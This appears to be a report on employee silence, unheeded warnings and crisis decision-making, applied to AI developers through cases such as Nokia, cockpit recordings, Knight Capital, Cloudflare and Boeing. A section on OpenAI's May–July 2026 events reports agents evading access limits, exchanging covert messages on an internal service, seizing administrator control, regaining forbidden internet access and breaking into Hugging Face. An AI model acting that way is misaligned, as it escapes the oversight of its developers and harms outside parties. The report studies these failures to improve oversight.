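For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also taking part-time MBA classes and worked in industries such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85%) recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. Only about half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up. The subject they most often avoided was the competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, while 35% mentioned problems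 with how the organisation worked or performed.

Most respondents gave several reasons. The most common fear, which 30% mentioned, was being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Slightly fewer (27.5%) worried about damaging relationships they relied on, and 25% thought speaking up would make no difference. Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, was less common, at 22.5%, and 20% did not want to hurt or embarrass somebody else. About a third also mentioned their inexperience or junior rank.

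Staff could therefore stay silent even at a company that has never punished anyone. The answers about futility also suggest that poor listening can lead to silence, because people who have seen managers ignore one concern have less reason to raise the next. Silence can hide a problem that many people know about. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

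The 85% figure is the share of participants who had kept quiet at least once in their current jobs, which they had held for four years on average. Nobody counted how often they had spoken up. The participants had also volunteered for a study they knew was about this subject, and most of their concerns had little to do with physical danger.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the beliefs behind this reluctance in four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation. They identified five beliefs that employees tend to take for granted:

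- A boss will take criticism of a procedure personally.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Going over the boss's head is wrong.
- So is embarrassing the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages a career.

People held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. If employees bring the beliefs behind this silence from earlier jobs, even an approachable manager may not hear everything they could say.

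The belief that staff need solid data before speaking up is probably the most harmful one for safety testing. A careful biologist halfway through a study has only partial results and may feel it would be unprofessional to alarm the chief executive with them. In a crisis, the launch may go ahead before the data are solid enough to mention.

### Nokia after the iPhone

The best-known study of silence in a technology company under threat is about Nokia, the Finnish phone maker. Nokia made half of all smartphones sold worldwide at the end of 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, but by 2013 it had given up making phones. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) uses 76 interviews with Nokia's former top managers, middle managers and engineers, and with outside experts, to explain why the company failed to produce a competitive phone.

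Nokia's executives had good information about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and the chief executive ordered staff to work on touch screens. One top manager was horrified to learn that the iPhone would run on an operating system derived from the one Apple had developed over decades for its computers. Executives also feared that investors would punish a single bad quarter.

Nokia's top managers passed the pressure on to middle managers without explaining how serious the threat was. One executive knew that Symbian, Nokia's main smartphone operating system, needed replacing, but was afraid to say so publicly in case sales collapsed. The chief executive played down the iPhone in public. Many middle managers therefore saw little to worry about. Several considered the iPhone a bad phone because it lacked the faster 3G connection that Nokia's phones had.

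Middle managers feared their superiors. They described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues, and an executive who hit a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Frequent reorganisations forced some of them to reapply for their jobs. When executives demanded new phones by dates that the software teams considered impossible, middle managers agreed. One recalled a supervisor ordering staff to move the points on a chart to make progress look better. Another said that his unit kept quiet about a delay because it expected a different unit to admit to one first.

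Executives rewarded optimism. A software manager who told them a schedule was unrealistic lost some of his responsibilities, because someone else always promised to meet it. None of the top managers had much expertise in software, so they could not tell from a demonstration how much work remained. One remembered hearing repeatedly that a phone would be ready in a month or two, when it was a year or two away. Because the phone always seemed nearly finished, nobody started the longer repairs that Symbian needed.

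The executives learned how bad things were when the products came out. Nokia's first touch-screen phone was about 18 months late, and one top manager called the N97, its 2009 competitor to the iPhone, a total fiasco. In 2011 a new chief executive turned to Microsoft for software, and Microsoft later bought the phone business.

Fear explains a lot in this account, but the account comes from people looking back on a famous failure, and many of them had a reason to blame their bosses. Vuori and Huy reduced this problem by asking people at different levels about the same events and checking their answers against documents from the time. They also sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers. Only 37 replied, but 34 of them agreed with the main points.

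Nokia's executives ignored warnings, though the study is often told as a story about staff silence. Software staff typically raised a concern, executives kept up the pressure, and the staff gave in. A few managers who had made their names and fortunes were not afraid to object, but executives dismissed their views. Staff stayed silent partly because of how managers had treated people who spoke up.

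Vuori and Huy also disagree with part of threat-rigidity theory. The theory treats an organisation as if everyone in it perceives the same threat, whereas Nokia's executives and middle managers feared different things. The executives stuck to their plans because they had information that the plans were working, not because fear had narrowed their thinking.

An AI developer could deceive itself in the same way. Suppose, in the four-week case, the chief executive asks whether the biology study could finish in ten days, and the study's manager says yes for fear of looking obstructive. The biologists drop most of the participants and the hardest tasks. The chief executive believes the company has completed the study, and nobody at the top has knowingly taken a risk.

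AI developers have some protection that Nokia lacked. Many of their senior people are researchers who can question a test result themselves. Vuori and Huy point out that Apple's Steve Jobs also frightened his staff, but knew the iPhone's technology too well for them to mislead him. AI researchers can also probably find another good job more easily than a Nokia manager in Finland could, so they have less to fear from an angry boss. But a weak safety test may never come to light, unlike a faulty phone, which customers notice as soon as they try it.

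### Warnings in the cockpit

Most earlier research relied on surveys, simulations or imagined situations, in which people raise roughly 44% of their concerns. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, found a very different pattern in transcripts of recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, which killed 11,001 people in total.

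Research assistants went through 14,128 remarks by captains, first officers and flight engineers. They marked each one that raised a possible danger, then looked at the next three remarks to see whether the others ignored the concern, rejected it, agreed with it or acted on it.

Somebody raised a concern in all but two of the accidents. In one of those two, a bomb destroyed the aircraft, so the crew may have had nothing to warn about. Silence by the whole crew was rarely the problem. On a cargo flight that stalled and crashed, the flight engineer warned twice that the airspeed was low while the rest of the crew were trying to spot a light near the runway. On another flight, the first officer remarked twice that the altimeter was jumping around. The captain was looking for the ground and did not respond, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Both crews concentrated on one task and missed information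 about another, as threat-rigidity theory predicts for people under stress.

The study's results are mixed, although readers sometimes take them to show that crews usually ignored warnings. In 33 accidents, crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns. In 82, the researchers found only good responses. Some of those 82 crews heard the warning too late, and others could do nothing about the danger. One first officer reported engine trouble several times and his colleagues took it seriously, but the engines had already sucked in ice from the wings.

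Members of crews that responded poorly to concerns also raised fewer of them, especially if they were junior. This fits the answers about futility in the office interviews, although the relationship was weak and explained about 4% of the variation between accidents. Captains received better responses to their concerns than junior crew did. In countries where people more readily accept hierarchy, juniors spoke up less, but their seniors were not noticeably worse at listening.

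The study cannot show how much speaking up helps, because it includes only flights that ended in an accident and leaves out any where a first officer's warning prevented one. Noort and colleagues also could not know what crew members thought but did not say. Somebody who mentioned the weather may have kept quiet about the captain's flying. Even a remark about seeing a lot of birds counted as speaking up.

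In *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) looked more closely at the responses in the same kind of recording, drawn from 45 crashes and near misses. They concluded that good listeners act on a concern or try to work out what it means, while poor ones dismiss it or respond only for show. A good listener may still disagree, because some warnings are wrong and following them would make things worse.

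One of their cases shows how a sincere answer can fail even when nobody is afraid to speak or unwilling to answer. In 2017 an Air Canada crew preparing to land at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting. They told the controller they could see lights on the runway and asked for confirmation that they could land. The controller replied that the runway was empty, which was true, but did not ask about the lights. The crew accepted this and continued. Then a pilot on the ground said over the radio that the plane was heading for the taxiway, and the controller told the crew to abort the landing.

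### Whose life is at risk

Pilots have an unusually strong reason to speak up, because they will probably die if they are right and nobody acts. They also find out quickly whether a warning was justified. Vuori and Huy suggest that this is why people report problems more honestly on flight decks than in companies, where a lie can go unnoticed for months.

Hospital staff are closer to AI developers in this respect, because their mistakes mostly harm other people. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses' *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) announced the results of "Silence Kills 2.0", a survey of more than 3,500 American clinicians and healthcare administrators. 32% of respondents said they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, compared with 10% in a similar survey in 2005. Among people who had seen colleagues break rules,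 47% had confronted the person directly and fully expressed their concern, as had 53% of those who had seen colleagues make mistakes.

Far more people kept quiet in this survey than the cockpit study would suggest, even though they were trained professionals who knew that patients could be hurt. But a crew member counted as speaking up after one remark about a hazard, whereas the clinicians had to criticise a colleague face to face. The survey also relied on clinicians' own accounts of their behaviour on ordinary working days. Crucial Learning, which co-sponsored the survey, sells courses in difficult conversations, so it benefits if hospitals believe that silence is a serious problem.

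Whether people speak up seems to depend heavily on what the concern is about. They readily point out hazards that nobody is responsible for, such as ice or birds, but hesitate when the hazard is a colleague's work. At an AI developer, staff can raise a model's strange behaviour fairly easily, especially if finding it is somebody's job. Telling the head of research that a test is too weak to support the launch would be much harder.

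An acute crisis could make staff more likely to speak up or less likely. An engineer who can see a model attacking another company's computers has an obvious danger to report and little reason to wait. After a rival's release, the obvious danger is commercial. Someone who then asks for three more weeks of testing may look disloyal, and executives will have less time than usual to listen. In Driskell and Salas's experiment, juniors threatened with tear gas gave up their own answers more often, which suggests that some people would speak up once and then let the matter drop.

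### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

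A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the dismissals and how OpenAI had communicated them were making former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that OpenAI had dismissed them for conduct it had considered normal a month earlier, so the remaining staff could only guess what was still allowed. They asked the company to affirm publicly that employees could raise concerns and to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

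OpenAI gave a different account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the breach.

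The researchers' own explanations differ from one another, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported:

- Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason, which it gave only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
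- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI has not said what information each researcher mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It is also unclear whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs. The researchers deny giving The Information material for a September article about Astra, and say nobody asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. Without the missing details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable policy or used one to remove troublesome staff.

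The dismissals could frighten employees even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Employees know little more about them than outsiders do, and Morrison and Milliken's theory predicts that they will fill the gaps with rumour and probably overestimate the danger of speaking. A company that must keep the details private can limit this by stating plainly what employees may still do. The letter's request for written rules is sensible whoever is right about the dismissals.

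However, the evidence for a chilling effect is mostly the testimony of three former OpenAI employees who are in dispute with the company. They knew the staff well and may have heard from many of them. But nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's employees, or figures showing that they raised fewer concerns after October.

The letter is also evidence against long-standing silence among staff. The dismissed staff who wrote it say they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until they were dismissed. If that is true, fear of speaking does not explain why OpenAI failed to prevent the July breach, though such fear might affect how staff behave in the next crisis.

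The letter suggests how a crisis could cause silence later. The investigation of the breach was unprecedented, and OpenAI was still writing its policies on it while the work went on. Staff then have to improvise, and managers may later judge them by rules that were unclear at the time. Anyone who has watched this happen has good reason to do and say less in the next emergency.

### Dissent in public

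Other events of 2026 suggest that staff at AI developers have not fallen silent. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving the AI industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, wrote publicly that Coxon was "correct". The exchange prompted members of Congress from both parties to call for new rules. By the dismissed researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

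Coxon's statement is weak evidence about whether current staff feel free to speak, because somebody leaving the industry has less to lose. He resembles the few managers at Nokia whose wealth let them be blunt. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon is better evidence against silence, since he still worked at Anthropic at the time. But Hubinger is a prominent scientist, and Anthropic's chief executive was himself calling for slower progress that month. A junior employee who disagreed with the chief executive would be taking a bigger risk.

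These statements also concern the danger of AI in general. The office interviews suggest that many people who will sign a letter about the future of humanity would find it much harder to tell their manager that last week's evaluation was badly designed, though that information could change a release decision. Staff can therefore dissent in public and still stay silent about particular tests.

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost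 touch with how serious the risks were.

The sources' anonymity is weak evidence of fear inside the companies. Most employers restrict what staff may tell reporters, so even people who speak freely in meetings would ask a journalist not to name them. The reports of internal debate suggest that many employees had already voiced their views at work.

The complaint that executives are out of touch could support either explanation. Nokia's executives were out of touch because their subordinates misled them, but an executive could also hear every warning and discount it. Or the AI companies' executives may understand the risks well and disagree with these employees about what to do. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for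 more security, so its executives had evidently accepted at least some of the argument for caution.

In the best-documented public cases of failure at AI developers, staff raised concerns and managers didn't listen. The two OpenAI employees wrote to the right people about the weak monitoring and got a reply about the release schedule. But the public record is bound to make silence look rarer than it is, because journalists can find a warning email years later but have no trace of an engineer's decision not to write one. Nobody knows how many others at OpenAI had noticed the same problem and kept quiet.

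### Telling silence from unheeded warnings

An investigator can start with a piece of bad news and trace it up the management chain. Suppose that, in the four-week case, the biologists' first results show novices completing most of the steps needed to produce the pathogen, and the company launches anyway. If the biologists kept quiet, the result will appear in their notes and perhaps in private messages, but not in anything they sent to the launch team. If somebody softened the result, successive drafts will show the change. The first might report that four out of six novices had succeeded, the next that the model gave "some help", and the last that the findings were inconclusive. If executives disregarded the result, their inboxes or meeting minutes will contain the original figures.

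How executives responded to those figures also matters. They might have asked the biologists how reliable the result was, found a serious flaw in the study and launched for a good reason. Or they might have thanked the biologists and never mentioned the matter again. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* describes a method for coding such responses consistently, in real time or from transcripts. The method was developed using flight-deck conversations, but researchers could code an AI developer's chat logs and recorded meetings in a similar way.

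Records made at the time are much more reliable than interviews held after something has gone wrong, when executives have a reason to say they weren't told and employees have a reason to remember giving warnings.

The number of concerns that staff report is hard to interpret on its own. In the cockpit study, crews raised fewer concerns but responded to them better after airlines began teaching crew resource management, a form of teamwork training, in the early 1980s. Noort and colleagues suggest that people may have had less need to repeat themselves once others listened. If reports at OpenAI fell after October 2026, staff might be afraid to speak up, or managers might be dealing with problems the first time they heard about them.

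An anonymous survey could separate these explanations by asking employees whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves in the past month, and why. Silence would be the main problem if many had done so and few had made reports, whereas poor listening would be the main problem if most had spoken up but heard nothing back. The company would have to run the survey regularly in quiet periods to have a baseline for comparison during a crisis. Before blaming managers for ignoring a warning that proved right, investigators would also need to know how other ignored warnings turned out, including the false alarms.

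### Why the remedies differ

If staff are silent, the company has to make it easier to speak up. Morrison and Milliken recommend that managers ask for bad news regularly, reward people who bring it and provide a way to report problems anonymously. Where silence is entrenched, they think new senior managers may help, because employees will otherwise doubt that anything has changed. A chief executive with only days to decide could ask the biologists directly for their partial results and say that a guess is acceptable, which would address the belief that only solid data are worth mentioning.

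Nokia eventually tried something similar. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) examines how the company moved from phones to network equipment between 2007 and 2013. According to *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), an account of the same research, the board enforced new rules for conversations with top managers, which increased trust. The board had them consider many options instead of defending one plan, and encouraged them to look at data that contradicted their instincts. These changes were aimed as much at the people receiving the news as at those delivering it.

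If managers hear warnings and disregard them, a new reporting channel will not fix the problem, and the company needs to change how it handles reports after they arrive. It could require a named executive to answer each serious concern in writing before a launch and explain any decision to proceed. OpenAI's rule that teams should pause an activity unless they can rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes goes further, because it does not depend on persuading a busy executive. Whistleblower protection and outside evaluators can also help, provided that both remain effective under pressure.

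Training may improve listening too. Cockpit crews responded better to concerns after crew resource management training began, but mainly in countries with less respect for hierarchy. Accident records alone cannot show that the training caused the improvement, because aircraft and procedures also changed over the same decades.

When a company has both problems, it makes sense to fix listening first. A company that invites concerns and then ignores them gives employees more evidence that speaking up is futile, and Morrison and Milliken warn that trust is very hard to restore once lost. Some warnings will fail even if staff speak early and executives believe them, as happened to the crew whose engines had ingested ice. If the biologists report a bad result one week before the launch and the safeguards take a month to build, the company needs a later launch date.

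## Outages: whether restoring service displaces finding the cause

An automated alarm usually gives the first warning of an outage, and one or two engineers may have to act before any manager hears about it.

### How staff handle an outage

Most technology companies respond to outages in roughly the same way. Monitoring software detects a problem, such as a rise in errors, and alerts whoever is on call. That person judges how serious the problem is and brings in colleagues if necessary. If the trouble started just after a software update, they usually roll back to the previous version. Otherwise they might restart the service, rebuild it or write a quick fix. Once the service is working again, staff investigate the cause and decide how to prevent a repeat.

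Restoring service first usually makes sense, because customers are losing money or getting frustrated, and a rollback can work before anyone understands what was wrong with the update. But once the service is back, engineers have to fit the investigation around their normal work. They may also stop at the first cause that explains the downtime, even if another problem led to that cause.

How a company classifies a failure can determine who investigates it. If it counts as technical, it goes to infrastructure engineers, who mostly care about keeping the service running. If the model's behaviour caused the failure, safety researchers should be involved too, but they may never hear about it. Engineers who think they are only repairing a server may then decide whether to turn the model back on.

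### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of orders by mistake, which cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

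The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new trading programme that morning. To take part, Knight had installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so orders with that setting triggered the old function on that server. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that stopped the function once an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

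Knight's staff could have caught the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and the disused function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Passing the limit did not automatically stop the orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the problem was.

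Knight's technology team searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Rolling back was a reasonable first guess because the system had failed just after an update, but it made things worse because orders then triggered the dangerous old function on those servers too.

Knight's staff kept the router connected while they looked for the cause. Disconnecting it would have stopped the unwanted orders before anyone understood them, but it would also have interrupted customers' trading on the first morning of the new programme. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The loss averaged more than $10 million per minute of the malfunction, so even a short delay to get permission would have been very expensive.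 The SEC's order does not record whether anyone suggested disconnecting.

The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with another trading firm within a year. The $12 million penalty was small compared with the loss. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

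Knight had received a milder warning ten months earlier. After a disaster drill in October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally kept using the test data when real trading resumed, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, and the SEC criticised it for preventing only an exact repeat.

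### Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies and protects their sites from attack. On 5 December 2025 part of its network failed for about 25 minutes, affecting customers that accounted for around 28% of the web traffic it serves. The failure happened without an attack, while Cloudflare's engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a critical security flaw disclosed that week in React, a popular tool for building websites.

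Cloudflare (2025) published its explanation the same day. Engineers were increasing how much of each web request the company's firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They released the change gradually so that any fault would show up on a few servers first. During the release, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off, using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. This triggered a years-old bug, and many of the company's older servers started returning errors.

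Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes later, and engineers reversed the change 21 minutes after that. The rollback worked because the latest change had caused the failure and the earlier settings were safe.

Cloudflare's account only partly supports the view that urgency made the engineers skip the gradual release. They took care with the urgent change, but the minor change of switching off the tool caused the outage. They switched it off with a standard procedure that had worked in several earlier incidents but had never been used on this type of rule. Pressure may have made them think less about a step that looked incidental, as threat-rigidity theory would predict, but they might also have followed the same procedure on a quiet day.

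Cloudflare already knew that changes could spread too fast. On 18 November a similar failure had disrupted its network for more than two hours, also after a change meant to improve customers' security. Cloudflare then told hundreds of customers that it would stop single updates from causing widespread damage. It believed the planned work would have helped on 5 December, but 17 days had not been enough to finish it. Cloudflare had found the cause of the November outage quickly, but the repair took longer.

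After the second outage, Cloudflare froze changes to its network. On 19 December it announced a "Code Orange", which put the repairs ahead of all other work (Cloudflare, 2025). It later reported that it had completed them.

One of Cloudflare's planned repairs shows how an outage can lead a company to favour availability over protection. When a configuration file is faulty, Cloudflare wants its systems to fall back on a version known to work or let traffic through without a security score, instead of blocking it. Engineers call this failing open. It is sensible for many websites, and Cloudflare expected to let customers choose whether some services fail open. An AI developer faces a similar choice about the filters that block requests for help with weapons. If a filter crashes, the company can let the model answer without it or take the model offline. Engineers who have just been through a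 long outage may prefer to keep the model running, so the company should decide well before the filter fails.

### OpenAI's decisions from May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems got around limits on their access, used an internal software service to exchange messages, and eventually broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had several chances before the break-in to find out what was happening.

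In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the messages, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom the team told. Training continued, and on 11 June the company began training a new, highly persistent experimental model that could reach the same service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarizes a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, gives the 11 June date.

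On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a test of hacking ability and found that the agents were using the service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator-level control of the service the day before and kept it until the service failed.

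The test's purpose makes the advice easier to understand. OpenAI had told these agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so signs of hacking were less surprising there than anywhere else in the company. The on-call staff may have taken them for a strange but harmless side effect. It was also a Saturday, when they may have had fewer colleagues to ask.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it stopped working. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and WIRED points out that the company has not explained the delay. Responders then found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version online less than six hours after opening a security incident. They also blocked the route the agents had used to gain control and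 told the software's maker about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by early 8 July agents had unauthorised internet access again.

The responders found and fixed a technical cause and kept the evidence, which would have been a good response to an ordinary break-in. But they restarted the tests without establishing why agents had taken over the service. Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the server and fixing one flaw while continuing to train the same models. OpenAI's later findings partly support this criticism. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July came from a model trained while the old board existed, and the company found that the model's training had rewarded similar behaviour. Part of the cause was therefore in the model, and repairing the server could not fix it.

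Accounts differ on how much the responders knew about the messages. In its August summary, OpenAI describes clearing the message board as a side effect of the rebuild and says nobody yet understood what the messages implied for safety. Willison lists deleting them among the repairs, which makes it sound deliberate. If it was, somebody knew about the messages and thought deleting them was enough. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". OpenAI's responders on 27 June had known about the message board, but that information had apparently not reached the people leading the response in July.

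Hurrying to restore the service probably did not destroy the evidence, because OpenAI had preserved the storage. More time would have helped only if someone had thought to ask what the agents were saying to one another. The team that saw the messages in May might have raised that question if the people leading the response had known to consult them.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to more suspicious activity by its agents, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July the responders asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while investigating its own break-in. OpenAI then realised that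 both companies were probably investigating the same incident, and afterwards halted its research more widely.

### Pressure, misclassification and authority

OpenAI has published the dates of these decisions but little of the reasoning behind them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside inquiry covered only 7 to 13 July, so it left out all the earlier staff decisions. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone mentioned a release date on 27 June or felt pressure to restart the tests on 7 July.

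The best evidence of pressure comes from the New York Times investigation of OpenAI, which The Straits Times also carried. When two employees emailed executives about weak monitoring months before the breach, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast. The on-call staff may have absorbed the executives' priorities, but nobody has shown that they knew about the emails.

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blames greed and thinks the company should replace its management. If greed is the whole explanation, the outage did not distort OpenAI's decisions, because the company would have made the same choices without it.

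Misclassification of the incidents explains the decisions at least as well as pressure does. Staff apparently treated the June alert as part of a hacking test and the July outage as a software security breach. Both labels were partly right, but neither led anyone to ask whether something was wrong with the models. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such model behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

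Unclear authority is another plausible explanation. OpenAI plans to define who may pause an activity or approve restarting it, which suggests that staff were unsure about this in June. 杨 reports that, according to employees, Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the everyday security decisions, while the chief executive was less involved. It is unclear whether on-call staff were expected to contact either of them on a Saturday about an odd alert. People who are unsure whether they may stop an expensive test will often leave it running, even when nothing threatens the company.

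Hindsight also makes it easy to judge these decisions too harshly. Readers know which alert came before a break-in, but the on-call staff did not, and OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. This defence is stronger for 27 June than for 7 July. By then the responders had found a serious compromise linked to the agents' own credentials, and waiting a few more days to understand it would have been a reasonable precaution even without knowing what came next.

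### What the outages suggest about the four views

Threat rigidity fits Knight's 45 minutes fairly well. The staff were losing money fast, made a familiar repair and did not use the 97 emails that pointed to the fault. But they had overlooked those emails before the market opened, when there was no crisis, so threat cannot be the only reason. The theory fits OpenAI less well. On 27 June nothing had failed yet, so the on-call staff had little to feel threatened by, and the July outage hit a research service that customers never used. Authority did not move upwards either. Senior executives became closely involved only once OpenAI understood the scope of the activity, and by then the company was consulting more people, including outside experts.

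There is little sign of the gambling that prospect theory describes. The SEC describes Knight's staff trying to find a fault, which suggests that they did not keep the router connected in the hope of avoiding a certain loss. The people who approved OpenAI's return to testing apparently thought they had fixed the problem. Their decision would have been a gamble if they had known that the agents might break out again.

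All three cases support the view that everyday pressure and neglect do more harm than crisis pressure. Knight had left disused code on its servers for nine years, Cloudflare's bug was also years old, and OpenAI had been running its tests with weak monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, better monitoring in June would probably have helped more than a calmer response in July.

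It is harder to say whether OpenAI's staff had come to accept the warning signs as normal, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings. If the on-call staff on 27 June had never heard about the messages seen in May, they could not have become used to them, and the company's problem was instead that one team's discovery did not reach another.

The outages also give some support to the view that crises make companies safer, since each company made real repairs. But Knight in 2011 and OpenAI after its July outage fixed little beyond the immediate fault. OpenAI made much broader changes after the breach, only two weeks later. By then there was an outside victim, and staff also understood much better what the agents had done, so it is hard to tell which of these led to the broader changes.

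OpenAI's logs could show how much pressure mattered. If on-call staff usually let tests continue after similar alerts, even when no release was near, the schedule probably had little to do with their advice on 27 June. Researchers could also show the same alert to on-call engineers at several developers, tell half that a launch depended on the test, and count how many in each group stopped it. If most engineers in both groups let the test run, their employers would need to train them to recognise this kind of alert and tell them plainly that they may stop a test.

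## Rival releases: whether launches are brought forward at the cost of testing

When a rival overtakes a company, the company's managers have more time to decide what to do than engineers have during an outage. Critics of the launches that follow often conflate three claims: that the company moved its launch forward, that it did less testing, and that the product was less safe as a result. Any of these can be true without the others. A company might bring a launch forward after finishing every test, cut short a test that would have found nothing, or complete its tests and launch despite bad results.

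### Boeing's 737 MAX

The closest parallel from an older industry is Boeing's decision to build the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the aircraft's origin to a rival's launch. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Much of the report relies on Boeing's own emails and presentations, which are harder to dismiss.

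In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. In January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees that Boeing would probably not put new engines on its competing 737. He preferred to build a new small aircraft for around the end of the decade. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, called Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing had changed its mind by 20 July, when American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus but also promised to buy 100 737s with new engines, the model that became the MAX.

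An industry analyst estimated at the time that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the old one about $3 billion. Boeing therefore had sensible reasons for its choice, apart from the threat of losing American.

The schedule shaped the work that followed, and managers kept a countdown clock in the programme's conference room. To save money, Boeing in 2012 cut 2,000 hours of work from regression testing (checking that changes have not broken anything that used to work) of the aircraft's electronics. It considered cutting 3,000 hours of support for flight tests and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator for the same reason.

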